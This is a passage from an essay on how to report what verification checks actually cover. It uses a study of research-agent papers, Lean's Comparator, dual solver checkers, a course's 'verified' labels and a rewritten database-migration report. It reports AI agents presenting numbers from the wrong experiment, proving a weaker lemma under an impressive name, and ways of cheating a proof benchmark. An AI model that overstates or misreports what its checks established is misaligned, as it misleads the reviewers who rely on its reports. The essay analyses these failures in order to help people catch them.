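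A report can list which statements each check covered, what property it tested, and which checks were not run. Readers are then less likely to confuse checked and unchecked statements, or to treat a pass as support for a different property. The list also stops them from taking a missing result as a good sign, just as "verified" labels stopped readers from assuming that news headlines without a warning were accurate. A short reason for skipping a check, such as how long it would have taken, helps readers judge how suspicious to be.

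The table can backfire, though, if readers treat "not checked" as "false". *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) shows how harmful that could be. The researchers tried to trace numbers in papers written by AI research agents to the experiments they were supposed to describe. Two of them labelled numbers from 18 papers by hand, which left 211 real claims after they removed settings and extraction errors. Of these, 53 had no proper support. Only six were missing from the agent's files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

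A program that merely looks for a reported number in the files would accept nearly all of the 47. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a stricter checker:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each entry.
3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the claim only if the real number matches well and beats them all.

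One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the checker certified it because a file contained 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the checker didn't certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

The checker certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92 percent) were traceable. The researchers included extra certified claims in the labelled sample to measure this accuracy. After correcting for that, they estimate that the checker certifies 23 percent of claims. They send the uncertified claims to people and don't count them as evidence of misconduct.

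Out of 100 typical claims, the checker would certify 23 and leave 77. In the two samples, 57 and 72 percent of the uncertified claims were traceable, so between 44 and 55 of the 77 would be sound. A reader who took "uncertified" to mean "false" would reject more good numbers than bad ones. The published figures for the second sample imply that about 66 percent of all its claims were traceable, so the lack of a certificate should lower belief in a number only from 66 to 57 percent.

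Avoiding that mistake takes human time. The 99 papers the checker processed contained about 147 such numbers each. If the checker certified 23 percent of them, a person who spent five minutes on each of the others would need more than nine hours per paper. Few reviewers have that long, so many would probably reject the uncertified numbers or accept them without checking.

An AI model can help order the queue for human review. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted almost all the traceable claims but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted seven of the unsupported claims. Among claims that the researchers hadn't used to tune their methods, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable, so a person could leave claims that both accept until last.

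A certificate from this checker establishes only that a number came from the right recorded result. The experiment behind the number could still be worthless, so the table should label the number "traced to the run" instead of "verified".

### Auditing the statement as well as the proof

The table row for a machine-checked proof is reliable only to the extent that the formal statement matches the claim in words. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a series of steps, each guarding against more problems than the one before.

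| Step | What it adds | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the blue ticks | This theorem has a proof with no gap of its own | The files it builds on have no gaps or false axioms |
| Print the axioms | No gap or unexpected axiom lies anywhere beneath the theorem | The authors of imported libraries are honest |
| Replay the stored proof with lean4checker | The kernel accepts the proof again, which catches some tricks for slipping in unchecked theorems | No imported code has changed what the statement means |
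| Run Comparator | The theorem matches a statement that the reader trusts | That statement is right, and the tools work |

The Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, and a newer version recommends always using Comparator for any such proof. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the reviewer first writes the theorem without its proof in a trusted file. The author supplies another file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the author's file in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do. It then checks that the theorem statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

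This prevents an author from proving a weaker statement under an impressive name. The migration's reviewer might write:

*If K(A) and K(B) have no repeats and no number in common, every record in A or B appears unchanged in merge(A, B).*

The agent's lemma concerns only customer numbers, so Comparator would reject it whatever its name. Writing the statement would also make the reviewer think about customers who appear in both databases with different phone numbers. Somebody at the company has to decide which phone number to keep, because neither Lean nor the requirement that "no data is lost" determines that.

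Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is the right one. The benchmark Lean Eval counts a problem as solved whenever Comparator accepts the solution, so if a problem is misstated, someone could get credit for proving the wrong thing. Some challenges also require the solver to fill in a definition, and these are easy to cheat. Suppose the task is to answer "true" or "false" to the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver could give the hypothesis itself as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

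Handing that reading to another AI system is risky. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent got 89.5 percent of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. It also cites a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI systems had written for programs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in these gaps, but the figures come from other researchers. Human reading also takes effort, especially when a statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

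Adding a second checker addresses a different problem, which is bugs in the tools a checker relies on. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a system in which AI agents build checkers for solvers, the programs that verification tools use to answer questions such as whether any input can break a rule. For most kinds of answer, one group of agents builds a checker in the proof assistant Isabelle, and other agents build a faster one in the programming language Rust. The two rely on different proof tools and compilers, so a bug in one of those tools is unlikely to make both accept a wrong answer. In the evaluation, all 3,726 answers that the Rust verifier needed passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a single chain of tools checked the other 16.

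This reduces what has to be trusted, but both checkers follow the same specification, so neither would catch an error in it. As Philipp puts it, "The specifications matter most, and no tool can check them". Once reviewers have approved a specification, the system stops the coding agents from changing it, which also stops them from fixing any mistake the reviewers missed. While the agents were developing one specification, four of six reviews found faults in it, although the automated validator had reported full success every time. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agents that wrote the specifications, so they may have missed some of the same faults.

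### Records behind a label

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studies an economics course at a British university that gave students AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named teaching assistant had compared everything with the course's slides and readings. The label therefore covered agreement with those documents, and students who took it as a guarantee of correct economics were also relying on the slides. A scope statement that is accurate when written can also be wrong a year later.

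Some students relaxed when they saw the label. One had been "half-listening, waiting for a mistake" until then. Another said the verification made him more critical because he could ask deeper questions instead of checking facts. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to engage without ending their scrutiny. The evidence is thin because it comes from notes of informal interviews and feedback from 36 students after the exam. It also doesn't show whether any of them would have caught an error.

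Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep its credibility after the checking behind it has become cursory. They didn't observe this, but their figures show how it could happen. Producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on checking. If the course produced ten times as much in the same staff time, each set would get about three minutes, too little to listen to its ten-minute podcast, and could still carry the same label.

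One recommendation is to record what someone checked, who did it and when. This guards against applying an old pass to new material, and it lets an outsider see if the time spent on each item has fallen sharply. Amazon's table of verified functions serves a similar purpose for users of its cryptographic library. But a busy tutor can fill in a record as carelessly as they check a podcast, and students have little reason to open it.

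Software can enforce part of a record. Philipp's system never reports "verified" without a manifest, which lists all of the result's unproved assumptions. A tool searches the code for places where the agents told the verifier to accept something without proof, and it fails the build if the manifest doesn't match what it finds. But nobody outside the system has yet signed the manifests or tied them to a particular compiled program, so a user could have an accurate manifest that describes a different build from theirs.

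### The migration report, rewritten

The agent can apply all of these remedies to its report without running another check. It gives each claim its own row, states the scope beside the result, and links to a record of the revision, the tools and the time of each run. It also renames the lemma to `merge_keeps_customer_numbers`.

| Claim | Check and scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration file has the required fields, with values of the right kind | Schema validation. Nobody has compared customer number 48231 with the lawyers' request | Passed |
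| The interface uses the declared types | Type check of the interface only. Account numbers and user numbers share a type | Passed |
| Copying and merging give the expected output | 212 tests on 600 customers. The script copies 1,000 at a time, so no test reached a second batch | Passed |
| Merging keeps every customer number exactly once | Lean proof about a Lean version of the merge function, for lists without repeated numbers | Proved, but nobody has looked for repeats |
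| No data is lost | No comparison of complete records before and after | Not checked |
| Performance is unaffected | No timings, which would take seconds | Not checked |
| The change is secure | No security review, which would take weeks | Not checked |

This table's weakness is that the agent has to know which limits matter. If it doesn't realise that batch size matters, it will write "212 tests on 600 customers" and leave the reviewer to work out the rest. No published experiment seems to have tested whether code reviewers use such a table well. If every report had one, reviewers might learn to skip it, as shoppers skip the supplement notice.

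A reviewer who reads it has good reason not to approve the migration yet. Someone compares the customer number with the lawyers' request and finds two digits swapped. The reviewer asks for a rehearsal on a copy of the real databases, and the new database comes out 49 customers short. A query finds 40 repeated customer numbers, so the lemma doesn't apply until the company decides which records to keep. The agent times a customer lookup and finds that it forgot to build an index.

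The passes can also save the reviewer work. Once the repeats are gone, the reviewer gains little from testing further whether the Lean merge function drops customer numbers, and can better use the time to confirm that the production code behaves the same way as the Lean function.

Security remains the hardest decision. A specialist can use the second row to see which calls to check first: those that take both an account number and a user number, where the agent swapped the two. If the company can't wait weeks for a full review, a manager can have someone inspect those calls and then start by migrating a small group of customers. The manager now has to accept the remaining risk by name or postpone the migration, whereas in the original report "the change is secure" appeared below four passes and nobody had to decide anything about it.
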